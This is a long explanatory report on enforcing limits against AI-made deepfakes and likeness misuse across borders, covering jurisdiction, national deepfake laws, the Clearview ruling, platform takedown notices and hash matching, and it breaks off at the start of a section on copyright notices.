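# Enforcing limits on AI likeness misuse across national borders

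## Why a faked likeness crosses borders, and what it means to enforce a limit

Likeness misuse is the use of artificial intelligence to show or voice a real, identifiable person without that person's consent, whether in sexual images, fraud, advertising or false statements. The result is usually a deepfake, which is an image, video or recording made or altered by AI that appears to show a real person. Sexual deepfakes also fall under intimate image abuse, which means making, sharing or threatening to share real or faked sexual images of a person without consent.

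Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a research briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, found that a range of countries punish people who share sexual deepfakes of adults, and a smaller but growing number also punish people who make them. Such a law does little for a victim unless somebody can enforce it against an unwilling person or company, who in cases of likeness misuse is often abroad. Chmura (2026), in *Deepfake Regulation Accelerates After Grok Controversy*, a commentary on the sexualised images that users of the social network X made with its chatbot Grok, concluded that a victim's remedies depend heavily on where she lives and where the platform has its headquarters.

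### How much of it there is

Nobody has a reliable count of sexual deepfakes, partly because the people shown in them often do not know they exist. One rough measure is traffic to nudify tools, the apps and websites that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 websites that make sexual images or videos from uploaded photographs of real people. Between December 2025 and March 2026, those sites drew about 40 million unique visitors a month. That total probably counts some people more than once, since a visitor can use several sites, and it omits tools that ordinary web searches do not find. In 2023, the analysis firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors in a month across 34 providers.

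Surveys come closer to the number of victims. UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes within a year, based on household interviews with about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country. Estimates for adults vary. The consultancy Crest Advisory questioned 1,700 people in England and Wales for the police, and 7 per cent had appeared in a sexual or intimate deepfake, Paul reported for the broadcaster LBC. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in 10 countries in which the share was 2.2 per cent.

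Very few of these cases reach anyone who could help. Britain's national helpline for intimate image abuse received 63 reports of shared synthetic images in all of 2025, according to Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*. Mortimer says the number is low because people often make such images to impress their peers, so the woman pictured never finds out.

Fraud leaves a clearer trail, because people notice missing money. The FBI counted AI-related scams separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of those losses to investment scams. The count includes fake profiles and forged identity documents as well as cloned faces and voices, so it is too broad a measure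 of likeness misuse. The FBI concedes that it may also be too low.

### The parties to a case, and why they are far apart

A typical case has a victim, a maker, the provider of the tool the maker used, and a platform or site that shows the result. The tool and the site rely on firms that most victims never hear of: the registrar that sold the domain name, the hosting and delivery companies that keep the pages online, and payment processors. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) sort the technologies behind sexual deepfakes into 11 categories, from training datasets to search engines, app stores and payment processors. They argue that interventions fail because each one targets a single image, model or app, and another soon takes its place.

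A fake may be the work of more than one person. On the "Adult Requests" board of the forum 4chan, one user posts a photograph and another produces the fake. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a measurement study of the board, found that about 56 per cent of the targets were ordinary people rather than celebrities. So the requester may work in the victim's office while the maker lives on another continent, and neither may know the other's name.

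Ordinary commerce accounts for some of the distance between the parties. The largest social platforms are American companies with users nearly everywhere, so a victim in Britain or Brazil deals with a foreign company as soon as she files a complaint. Site operators create the rest deliberately. Domain records hid the owner of 80 per cent of the 181 sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined. One of the busiest had a company in England, with a residential address in Norwich, and another in Belize, and its terms of service specified Estonian law. The business that collected the customers' money was separate from the one that provided the service. The researchers could identify only 14 companies, with registrations as far apart as Argentina, Hong Kong and the Seychelles, and none was based in a single country with transparent ownership. Fourteen is a small sample, but operators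 who disclose no company are unlikely to be easier to find.

The firms that support these sites are much less scattered. Cloudflare, an American company that speeds up and protects websites, served 58 per cent of the sites, and the American registrar Namecheap sold 36 per cent of the domain names. The institute stresses that nothing suggests these firms know what they are supporting. Payments are harder to trace, because some sites show a familiar card checkout but settle the transaction in cryptocurrency.

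### Legislating, judging and enforcing

A state that wants to act on such a case needs jurisdiction, which covers three different powers: to legislate (apply a law to someone's conduct), to judge (hear a case about it) and to enforce (compel someone to obey). Ryngaert (2014), in *Jurisdiction*, describes them as a sequence, since a state that makes a rule normally expects it to be applied and carried out.

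Suppose a man in Lisbon sends threatening letters to a woman in Toronto. Canada can make it a crime to threaten people in Canada, even from abroad, and a Canadian court can hear the case. But Canadian police cannot arrest him or search his flat in Lisbon, and a Canadian bailiff cannot empty his Portuguese bank account. Only the Portuguese authorities can do those things in Portugal, unless Portugal agrees otherwise.

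The modern statement of this rule comes from the 1927 *Lotus* case. A French and a Turkish vessel had collided on the high seas, Turkish nationals had died, and Turkey had put a French national on trial. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, upheld Turkey's right to do so by its president's casting vote. According to Kamminga's *Extraterritoriality* (2020), it is still the case that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it, but may apply its laws to events abroad, and let its courts hear cases about them, if it has a sufficient connection to those events.

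The judges in 1927 went further, writing as if states could legislate for the whole world except where a specific rule forbade it. Kamminga points out that states have never behaved as though this were true. What counts as a sufficient connection is open to argument. The offender's nationality is the oldest and safest ground. The victim's nationality was long controversial but now meets less opposition, at least for some serious crimes. In commercial and other civil matters, states also rely on the substantial effects of foreign conduct at home, which is the obvious ground when a picture uploaded in one country harms someone in another.

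States treat the powers differently because two countries can forbid the same act, and have courts willing to hear the same case, without interfering with each other, but their police forces cannot both be in charge of the same street. In practice, Ryngaert argues, the test of whether a state has legislated too far is whether other states protest, and they protest less where they share the law's aim. If that is right, laws against sexual deepfakes should meet little resistance abroad, while laws against faked political speech will probably meet more, since countries disagree about how much of it to allow.

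A state still has ways to act against foreigners. Another state can consent, through a treaty or in a single case, and Kamminga notes that police forces often help one another through informal contacts. A state also keeps its full power over whatever is inside its own borders, including a foreign company's local office and bank account, the internet providers that carry its pages, and the man from Lisbon if he visits Toronto. Much of the practical work in a cross-border case is looking for people, companies or assets within the state's borders.

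### Four remedies

Enforcing a limit on likeness misuse can mean getting the material removed, identifying the maker, punishing someone, or getting compensation. People treat these as one thing when they ask whether "the law works", but a victim can get one and have no hope of another.

Removal is the only form of enforcement that may not need a state. A platform can delete an image under its own rules without anyone knowing who posted it. The Revenge Porn Helpline reported about 25,000 images for removal in 2025, most of them presumably real photographs, and Mortimer says over 94 per cent came down. That leaves up to about 1,500 still online, and the platforms that refuse are mostly overseas. Many victims also want only removal. Of 320 clients who told the helpline they had gone to the police, 244 said the experience was bad.

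Identification means linking an anonymous account to a person. Companies hold the records needed to do this and seldom give them to private individuals, so a victim who wants a name needs a court or police force with power over the company. She also has a reason to save copies of the posts and their web addresses before she asks for deletion, because a deleted post is poor evidence.

Punishment is up to the state, which usually has to identify the offender and then get hold of them. Compensation requires a defendant who can pay and whose assets a court can reach, so a victim may do better to sue the company behind the tool, or the platform, than a person who made the fake but has no money.

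### Two invented cases

Both of the following cases are invented, though each has close parallels in real life.

In the Manchester case, a woman who is not a public figure learns from a colleague that sexual deepfakes of her are online. Somebody made them from a holiday photograph on her social media page. A watermark in one corner belongs to a nudify tool run by a company registered outside both Britain and the United States. An anonymous account has posted the images on a large US platform, and they are also on a small site whose owner hides behind a domain privacy service and does not answer email.

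In the cloned-actor case, adverts on a large social network use a well-known actor's face and voice, cloned from old interviews, to recommend an investment scheme the actor never endorsed. Viewers in several countries click through, join a chat group and lose their savings. The registered advertiser is a company in yet another country, and new adverts appear under new accounts as fast as the old ones disappear.

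Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sued a company in Shenzhen over adverts that allegedly used celebrities to draw people in the United States, Japan and other countries into fake investment groups (Meta, 2026). It also sued two people in Brazil over adverts for fraudulent health products that allegedly used altered celebrity images and voices. These are Meta's own allegations, and Meta also sells the advertising space. The company says its protection scheme against such adverts covers the images of more than 500,000 public figures.

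The cloned-actor case has two sets of victims, who may need different laws and different courts. The actor has lost control of their face and voice, and the investors have lost money. The table shows whom each remedy would have to reach.

| Remedy | Manchester case | Cloned-actor case |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | The US platform; the small site's owner or, if he stays silent, the firms that keep the site online | The social network, again for each new advert |
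| Identification | The platform, for its account records; the nudify tool, for its uploads and payments | The social network, for its advertiser and payment records |
| Punishment | The maker, wherever he is; possibly the people who run the tool | The fraudsters and the people behind the advertising company |
| Compensation | The maker; possibly the tool's company | The fraudsters, for both sets of victims; possibly the social network |

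The Manchester woman does not know where the maker is, and he may well be close by. Among women who contacted the helpline, 53 per cent of perpetrators were current or former partners and another 12 per cent were people they knew. Mortimer reports these figures for all intimate image abuse, and they may not apply to deepfakes, which a stranger can make from any public photograph. If he lives in Manchester, British police can arrest him as soon as they have his name, and all they need from abroad is the evidence.

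## Which laws forbid the act, and whom they reach

The Manchester woman has screenshots, a watermark and the name of an anonymous account. The police, a regulator or a lawyer can't do much with these unless a law covers both what happened and the person or company responsible. Many laws cover only the person who shares a sexual image, not the colleague who asked for it or the firm whose software produced it.

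### Sharing, making and asking

Since 19 May 2025, U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has made it a federal crime to knowingly publish a sexual image of an identifiable person online without consent. When the image is a deepfake of an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the person shown did not voluntarily expose what it depicts in a public or commercial setting, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher harmed the person or meant to. Harm includes psychological and reputational harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the person shown is under 18. Threatening to publish a deepfake of an adult carries up to 18 months, compared with two years for the same threat with a real photograph.

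The Act does not criminalise making a sexual deepfake, asking for one, or selling the software that makes them. It covers pictures and video but not cloned voices. It also requires that a reasonable person, viewing the image as a whole, could not tell it from an authentic one. The Manchester images have a nudify tool's watermark in the corner, which a defence lawyer would certainly raise, though a small watermark may not matter much to someone looking at the whole picture. The Congressional Research Service points out in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* that Congress defined neither "knowingly" nor "publish", so it is unclear whether sending a fake to one friend counts as publishing. Some states go further. Bailie lists Texas, where producing such an image without consent can bring a year in prison, and Florida, where generating or soliciting one can bring five.

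England and Wales criminalise sharing, creating and requesting intimate deepfakes without consent. Since 31 January 2024 the Sexual Offences Act 2003 has made it a crime to share an intimate image, real or fake, without consent. The maximum sentence is two years if the sharer wanted to cause distress or humiliation or to obtain sexual gratification, and six months if prosecutors cannot prove such a motive. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added the offences of creating an intimate deepfake and requesting one, which came into force in February 2026. Neither depends on motive. Someone who makes a fake of a colleague is guilty even if they show it to nobody and mean no harm, unless they have a reasonable excuse or reasonably believe that the colleague consented. Only magistrates can try these two offences, so the maximum sentence is six months.

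The offence of requesting a fake fits what happens on the 4chan board, where one user posts a photograph and a stranger makes the fake. Because the request is itself the crime, a requester in England commits it there even if the stranger lives in Brazil and the police never find him.

This protection does not cover the whole United Kingdom. Scotland has consulted on making it a crime to create sexual deepfakes. As of August 2026, ministers in Northern Ireland were still preparing to make it a crime to create, request, share or threaten to share sexual deepfakes of adults.

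European Union law requires less. Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, requires member states to punish anyone who makes a sexual deepfake accessible to the public without consent, if this is likely to cause the person serious harm, or who threatens to do so to coerce somebody. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison. The directive does not require states to punish someone who makes a deepfake but keeps it private. Member states have until 14 June 2027 to comply and may go further, as the Netherlands does by punishing production and possession with up to a year in prison.

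South Korea has one of the widest laws. Making a sexual deepfake carries up to seven years in prison, and possessing, buying, saving or watching one carries up to three. Australia's federal offence, in force since September 2024, covers transmitting the material, with a maximum sentence of six years, or seven if the sender also made or altered it. Making a deepfake without transmitting it is left to the states, with maximum sentences of three years in Victoria and New South Wales and two in South Australia. New South Wales also covers intimate audio.

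The maximum sentences in Bailie's comparison range from six months for creating, in England, to ten years for sharing, in Canada. These maximums can also affect cooperation between countries, since many treaties on extradition and evidence apply only to crimes above a certain seriousness.

### Where the crime has to happen

English law covers someone in Manchester who makes the images, whatever he does with them, but whether it covers a maker who lives abroad depends on its clauses on territorial reach.

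English courts generally try a crime when a substantial part of it took place in England. In *R v Sheppard* (2010), the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men who had prepared racist material in England and uploaded it to a server in California. The men's location mattered more than the server's, which weakens the Manchester woman's case if the person who made the image was in another country. He would have made it entirely abroad, which seems to rule out the creation offence. The sharing offence is arguable because people in Manchester saw the image, but prosecutors would be relying only on the last step of the crime.

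The American crime covers publication "in interstate or foreign commerce", but it probably does not reach publication abroad. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), a share fraud case, the US Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce does not extend a statute to conduct abroad. Prosecutors would therefore want to show that the publication happened in the United States, which they could argue if the platform is American. The victim's nationality is irrelevant under the Act, so a woman who has never left Manchester can in principle be a victim of the crime.

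The EU directive expressly requires each member state to be able to prosecute when any part of the offence took place on its territory or when the offender is its national. The state's jurisdiction must also cover offences committed through online services accessed from its territory, wherever the provider is based. States may extend their jurisdiction to cases in which the victim is a national or a resident.

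South Korea's Criminal Act applies to foreigners who commit crimes against Koreans abroad, unless the act was lawful where they did it. Australia's federal offence covers conduct abroad that has a result in Australia, but a foreigner who acted wholly in another country has a defence if that country has no equivalent crime. Both rules are versions of dual criminality, the condition that conduct must be a crime in both countries. A victim in Seoul may therefore have no case against a man whose country has not criminalised the act, even though South Korea's law is among the strictest in the world. A new offence in his country could help her more than a longer sentence under South Korean law.

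### Laws aimed at companies

Legislators have written much broader clauses for companies. The Take It Down Act's rules for platforms began to apply on 19 May 2026. A platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. These rules cover any website or app that serves the public and mainly offers a forum for users' content, as well as sites that regularly publish intimate images without consent. The small site in the Manchester case might therefore be covered even if its owner picks all the pictures himself. Internet access providers and email are exempt.

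The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, enforces this duty. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, report that the FTC sent warning letters to at least 15 companies around the deadline. The Act does not require the platform or the victim to be American. The FTC's founding statute lets it pursue unfair practices in foreign commerce if they are likely to cause foreseeable injury in the United States or involve material conduct there. NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child exploitation, argues in *U.S. TAKE IT DOWN Act to have global impact* that the law offers "a measure of protection to children everywhere". That is probably right for the large American platforms, since a British victim can send them the same request as an American. The FTC has a much weaker claim to jurisdiction over a foreign site that shows a British woman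 to mostly European visitors.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 covers search engines and services that let users share content if they have "links with the United Kingdom". A service has such links if it has a significant number of British users or if the United Kingdom is one of its target markets. It also has them if people in the country can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content poses a material risk of significant harm to them. Under this last test, the Act can cover a foreign forum that has only a few hundred British visitors and does not target Britain. Since March 2025 these services have had to assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate image abuse, and take it down. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

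The European Union has banned nudification systems themselves. The ban was not in the AI Act amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, national governments added it in March 2026, while the European Parliament put forward an equivalent. Both adopted the amendments on 8 July. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The ban itself took effect on 2 December 2026, as the Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms.

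The wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Nobody may place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent to that generation. Read alone, this might outlaw most general image generators, so a further paragraph narrows it. Supplying a system breaks the ban in two situations:

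- Producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification, and the provider has not built in reasonable and adequate safeguards.

The EU ban covers an ordinary nudify tool because of its purpose. Safeguards matter for general tools, such as chatbots that also make pictures. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples, but how much of either is enough remains unsettled. The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines on the day the ban began. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) gives 8 January 2027 as the consultation's closing date.

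The ban covers providers anywhere in the world if they make the system available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, even if they don't charge for it. A nudify site in the Seychelles that serves customers in France breaks it. A site that blocks EU visitors probably does not, although the Act also covers foreign providers whose system's output is "used in the Union", which could be read to include a fake made elsewhere and seen in Europe. A hobbyist who gives away a model may also fall outside the ban, because his activity is not commercial. The general exemption for open-source software does not apply to banned systems.

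The AI Act does not reach the man who made the Manchester images, because its ban on use applies to "deployers", a term that excludes people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. The Act also does little to protect the Manchester woman if the tool has no customers in the Union. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, criticises the ban as rushed and objects that companies can still export systems prohibited within the EU. On that reading, a firm in the Union could build a nudify tool and sell it only to people in Britain.

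*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, the lower figure applies to small companies. Most nudify operators that have a company probably count as small, so their maximum fine would be 7 per cent of whatever turnover the authorities can establish.

| Law | In force | Forbids (sexual images only, unless noted) | Maximum penalty | Reach abroad |
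|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, crime | 19 May 2025 | Publishing, threatening to publish | 2 years; 3 if the victim is a minor | Publication "in interstate or foreign commerce"; probably needs a US element |
| US Take It Down Act, platforms | 19 May 2026 | Failing to remove within 48 hours | FTC civil penalties | Injury or material conduct in the US |
| England and Wales, sharing | 31 January 2024 | Sharing, threatening to share | 2 years | Substantial part of the crime in England or Wales |
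| England and Wales, creating and requesting | February 2026 | Making, asking for | 6 months | Same |
| UK Online Safety Act | Illegal content duties from March 2025 | Failing to deal with illegal content of any kind | £18 million or 10% of revenue | "Links with the United Kingdom" |
| EU Directive 2024/1385 | National laws due by 14 June 2027 | Sharing with the public, threatening to | Set nationally; at least 1 year | Part of the crime in the state, an offender who is its national, or online services accessed from it |
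| EU AI Act ban | 2 December 2026 | Supplying the tool; professional use | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Supply in the Union, or output used there |
| South Korea | Viewing and possession since October 2024 | Making, sharing, possessing, watching | 7 years; 3 for possessing or watching | Korean offenders anywhere; foreigners with Korean victims if the act is a crime locally |
| Australia, federal | September 2024 | Transmitting | 6 years; 7 if the sender also made it | Conduct or result in Australia, or an Australian offender |

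### How strong the link has to be

A legislature can give a law almost any territorial reach, but when a foreign company objects that the law reaches too far, a court has to decide how much connection to the jurisdiction is enough. The fullest recent discussion of this question is *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, decided by the Court of Appeal for British Columbia on 18 February 2026. The case is about facial recognition rather than deepfakes, but the complaint is similar in that a foreign firm took images of people's faces from the internet without asking.

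Clearview is an American company that copies photographs of faces from public websites, turns each into a numerical identifier and sells searches of the collection, mainly to police forces. It had more than three billion images in 2017 and 30 billion by 2023. Canadian privacy regulators began investigating in 2020, and the company stopped serving Canadian clients that July. British Columbia's privacy commissioner nevertheless ordered it in 2021 to stay out of the province's market and to make its best efforts both to stop collecting images of people there without consent and to delete those it had.

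Clearview argued that the province's privacy statute could not apply to a company with no business in the province. Both sides accepted the test, which Canadian courts call a "real and substantial connection". It depends on the relationship between the province, the subject of the law and the company, and the result must be fair to the outside company and respect order between jurisdictions. Clearview met the test while it was marketing itself in the province, because doing business there is enough. The parties disagreed about the years after it left, when it kept collecting images of faces.

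The court held that collecting the faces was enough to bring Clearview under British Columbia's privacy law. An older Canadian case on downloaded music had considered the locations of the content provider, server and end user, but the judges gave those factors less weight because the internet has made physical location matter less. They focused on Clearview's business, which needed faces from everywhere. Clearview told the court that it could not exclude British Columbia, so the judges considered access to the province essential to its operation. They also gave weight to the importance of privacy, and to the fact that deciding the other way would make any firm collecting personal information through a global search engine immune from domestic privacy law.

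Clearview's best objection was that one photograph of one British Columbian, on a server anywhere in the world, would now bring a company under the province's law. The judges replied that the case before them instead concerned systematic collection on an enormous scale. They answered the complaint that many regulators might claim authority over the same company at once by quoting an earlier securities case, which treats such overlap as "a feature, not a flaw". They also rejected the argument that a company can escape an order by leaving the market. During litigation in Illinois, Clearview had agreed to take steps to stop collecting the faces of residents there, and it had never explained why it could not do the same for British Columbia.

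*Beyond BC*, a commentary by the Canadian law firm BLG, concludes that a business with no physical presence in British Columbia can still be subject to the province's privacy law. The ruling may not be final, because Clearview asked for permission to appeal in April 2026. The Supreme Court of Canada's file for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026) showed no decision by early June. The judgment concerns the power to legislate and does not give Canadian officials access to Clearview's servers.

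Under this reasoning, some companies involved in likeness misuse are easier to reach than others. The social network in the cloned-actor case sells advertising in every country where it shows the adverts, so it does business there, and even Clearview accepted that doing business is enough. The same is true of a nudify tool with paying customers in the victim's country. The difficult case is a tool whose only connection with Britain is that one foreign customer uploaded one photograph of a woman from Manchester. That looks much like the single photograph in Clearview's objection, and the operator could add that its customers supply the faces and it does not search for them. A regulator might answer that the tool, like Clearview's software, is made to process pictures of anybody, anywhere, but the judges tied their decision to the scale of the collecting. A regulator preparing such a case is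 therefore likely to gain more from evidence of local customers than from further evidence of local victims.

### When the likeness is not sexual

Almost none of the laws described so far help the cloned actor. The Take It Down Act, the English, Korean and Australian offences, the EU directive and the AI Act ban all concern sexual or intimate material, so an advert in which the actor, fully clothed, recommends an investment scheme breaks none of them.

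The people who lost money are better off, because fraud is a crime nearly everywhere, whether it was committed with a cloned face or a printed brochure. In England fraud carries up to ten years in prison, and the Criminal Justice Act 1993 lets English courts try it if the loss occurred in England and Wales, even if the fraudsters did everything else abroad. That rule reaches far more conduct abroad than the one for sexual deepfakes. American wire fraud carries up to 20 years. Romero-Moreno, in *The enforced technical mandate*, a 2026 journal article on deepfake fraud, still finds the legal response fragmented. He points to a gap of twelve months between the AI Act's new bans and its rules for high-risk systems, which do not apply until December 2027. Fraud law also protects the people who were deceived, so the actor whose likeness was used is mainly a witness.

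In the United States the actor would turn to the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name or image. This right comes from state law, and states differ on whether it covers a voice and whether it survives death. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects the voice, including a simulated one, and makes suppliers liable for tools whose primary purpose is producing unauthorised likenesses. New York's statute covers a likeness or voice used "within this state" for advertising or trade. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025) a federal court in New York let two voice actors pursue claims under that statute against a company they accused of cloning their voices, but dismissed their federal trademark claims. An actor can therefore use the New York statute to sue over adverts shown to New Yorkers, but needs another law to cover the viewers in Japan.

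A federal right would at least replace the patchwork of laws within the United States. The NO FAKES Act, which members of both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance, enforceable against people who publish replicas and products designed mainly to make them. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

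English law has no general right to one's own image. A celebrity can sue for passing off if the public wrongly believed she had endorsed a product, as Rihanna did successfully over T-shirts sold by Topshop. That claim might help a well-known actor, but not a private person whose face a scammer used in a fake testimonial, since her name would not lead anyone to buy anything.

DLA Piper's *Deepfakes and the law* (2026) describes how several continental European countries protect the likeness of any person, not only celebrities. Germany requires consent before anyone distributes a recognisable image of a person, including an AI-generated one, and also protects the voice. Spain gives similar protection and is considering draft legislation that would expressly cover AI imitations, especially in advertising. China's civil code protects likeness and voice, and its courts have held that using a synthetic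 celebrity voice to promote products infringes those rights. These are mostly civil claims, which an individual has to bring and pay for. Data protection law is another option in the EU, because a recognisable face or voice is personal data and creating or spreading a deepfake without consent will usually be unlawful.

Italy has gone furthest in criminal law. A law adopted in September 2025 sets a prison sentence of one to five years for spreading AI-generated or altered images, video or audio of someone without their consent, if the material could deceive people about its authenticity and causes unjust harm. The offence covers more than sexual material, so it would include the cloned actor, a forged recording of a politician and a fake confession by a schoolteacher. Italian criminal law treats an offence as committed in Italy if the act or its result occurred there even in part, so the law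 should reach foreign adverts that harm someone in Italy.

Denmark has instead tried to build the right into its copyright law. Under the government's 2025 draft, people could object when somebody shared a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent. The right would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions for satire and parody. The government planned for the law to take effect on 31 March 2026, but at the end of August Bailie still described amendments in preparation and a continuing debate over whether copyright was the right framework. By December, Olson (2026) described a "new deepfake regime" in *Denmark's unique deepfake law*, which individuals can use to get material taken down under the EU's platform rules. His article is sponsored content from the firm where he is a partner, so it is weak evidence that the act is in force. A claimant should check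 the Danish official gazette before relying on the act.

The Danish approach would help the cloned actor because platforms already have procedures for copyright complaints. But copyright is normally territorial, so a Danish right over the actor's face would cover only what people in Denmark can see, and the investors in the other countries could still watch the advert.

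## Getting the image taken down

Platforms have removal procedures for much more than copyright. Victims can use most of them for free, without hiring a lawyer, going to court or knowing who posted the image. Some firms still charge frightened people for help. In October 2026, the FTC (2026) sued Digital Forensics, alleging that the firm misled victims of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) into believing its services would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A federal court has temporarily halted the firm's activities.

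### A notice to the platform

The request that victims can make under the Take It Down Act is short. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists what it must contain:

- the signature, which can be electronic, of the person shown or of somebody she has authorised
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is non-consensual
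- contact details

A victim doesn't have to prove that the image is fake, name whoever posted it or attach a police report. The 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request, so describing where to find the image deserves the most care. If she links to a profile page and the post is three months back, the platform has a reason to reply with questions instead of deleting the image.

The platform's duty to look for identical copies is vaguer. Orrick considers it unclear what counts as "reasonable efforts" to find them. The word "identical" is also a problem, because a cropped or mirrored copy arguably doesn't qualify.

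The Act covers forums for users' content, which the FTC says include messaging services and gaming platforms as well as social networks. The Act does not cover an ordinary newspaper's site, where readers' comments are incidental.

The Manchester woman can use all of this, because the Act's definition of who may make a request doesn't depend on nationality or residence. She doesn't need an account on the platform either, according to FTC guidance summarised by the legal blog Inside Privacy. But she can't sue a platform that ignores her, because only the FTC can enforce the duty, with civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request is one violation, a site that ignores 100 of them risks penalties of up to about $5.3 million.

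Britain has had its own 48-hour rule since 29 June 2026, when an amendment to the Online Safety Act took effect. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) describes a report much like the American one. The person reporting identifies the content, gives contact details, and declares that the content is an intimate image shared without consent and that they are the person shown or act for that person.

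The British rule is wider than the American one because it also covers search engines and content that the provider identifies as "the same, or substantially the same", which should include the cropped copy. But it requires providers to run proportionate systems designed to meet the deadline, so a platform that misses one image has not necessarily broken the law. A provider commits a crime if it ignores a formal order from the regulator, Ofcom, to fix its handling of intimate images, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026).

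### Fingerprints of known images

Hash matching can help remove posts that a victim hasn't found and so can't report in a notice. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Platforms can compare hashes to find copies of a known image without sharing the image.

The main hash database for adults is StopNCII, which the British charity SWGfL runs alongside the Revenge Porn Helpline. A victim selects the image on her own phone or computer, which calculates the hash. Only the hash leaves the device, and participating platforms check uploads against it. Victims who were under 18 in the image use a similar NCMEC service called Take It Down, which is older than the Take It Down Act and separate from it.

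A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash records the rough pattern of light and dark, so a resized or slightly altered copy gets a similar hash. PDQ, the perceptual hash that StopNCII uses for photographs, is a string of 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about half of the 256 places, and platforms commonly treat two pictures as a match if their hashes differ in about 30 places or fewer. Raising that threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures. For video, StopNCII has relied on cryptographic hashes, so a clip re-saved in another format no longer matches.

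Since 30 September 2026, Ofcom's code of practice has recommended hash matching for certain services. A service that uses another method must show that it works equally well. Under Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a service at high risk of intimate image abuse is in scope if it is mainly pornographic, stores or shares files, or has more than 700,000 monthly British users. Large services are in scope even at medium risk. Services in scope should scan existing content as well as new uploads, and Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) sets StopNCII as the minimum standard for their hash databases.

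The measure applies only to content that users communicate publicly, so it does not cover a fake that circulates in a private group chat, although Ofcom considers messaging services particularly high-risk. Each hash also identifies only copies of one picture. If the man who made the Manchester images uses the same tool to make another fake from the same holiday photograph, it will have a new hash and will not be matched until the woman finds and submits it.

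UK ministers want victims to have to report an image only once, according to a government press release. Parliament has given them powers to do this, including one to set up an official register of intimate images and require providers to remove any image on it. A register could reach companies that never joined StopNCII, but a company with no presence in Britain could ignore it, as it can other British requirements.

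### Search results and European notices

Search engines can't delete a page from somebody else's site, but they can stop showing it in results. Google and Microsoft's Bing both accept requests to delist sexual images, real or fake, that the person shown did not agree to. Since 2024, when Google grants such a request, it also looks for duplicates and tries to filter explicit results out of similar searches for that person. For an ordinary person, delisting may solve most of the problem, since a colleague or future employer will search for her name rather than visit an obscure site directly.

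The EU's Digital Services Act offers another kind of notice. It covers every hosting service with users in the EU, wherever the company is based, and anyone can send a notice, including people outside the EU. The notice must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact web address, and normally include the sender's name and email address with a statement of good faith. The Act sets no fixed deadline, but a host that leaves content up after a notice makes its illegality obvious can lose its legal immunity for that content.

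EU law and the laws of the member states determine what counts as illegal. The Manchester woman would therefore do better to cite a specific rule, such as Germany's consent requirement for images of recognisable people or EU data protection law, than to call the picture abusive. She could also ask for help from a trusted flagger, an organisation whose notices platforms must handle first.

The European system depends partly on people being able to find the reporting form. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram use unnecessary steps and confusing designs that make it harder to report illegal content. Meta disputes this.

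### A copyright notice

Copyright law can be used to remove a sexual deepfake because the maker usually started from somebody's photograph. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 lets the owner of a work notify a platform of an infringing copy. A platform that doesn't act quickly can lose its protection from copyright lawsuits.

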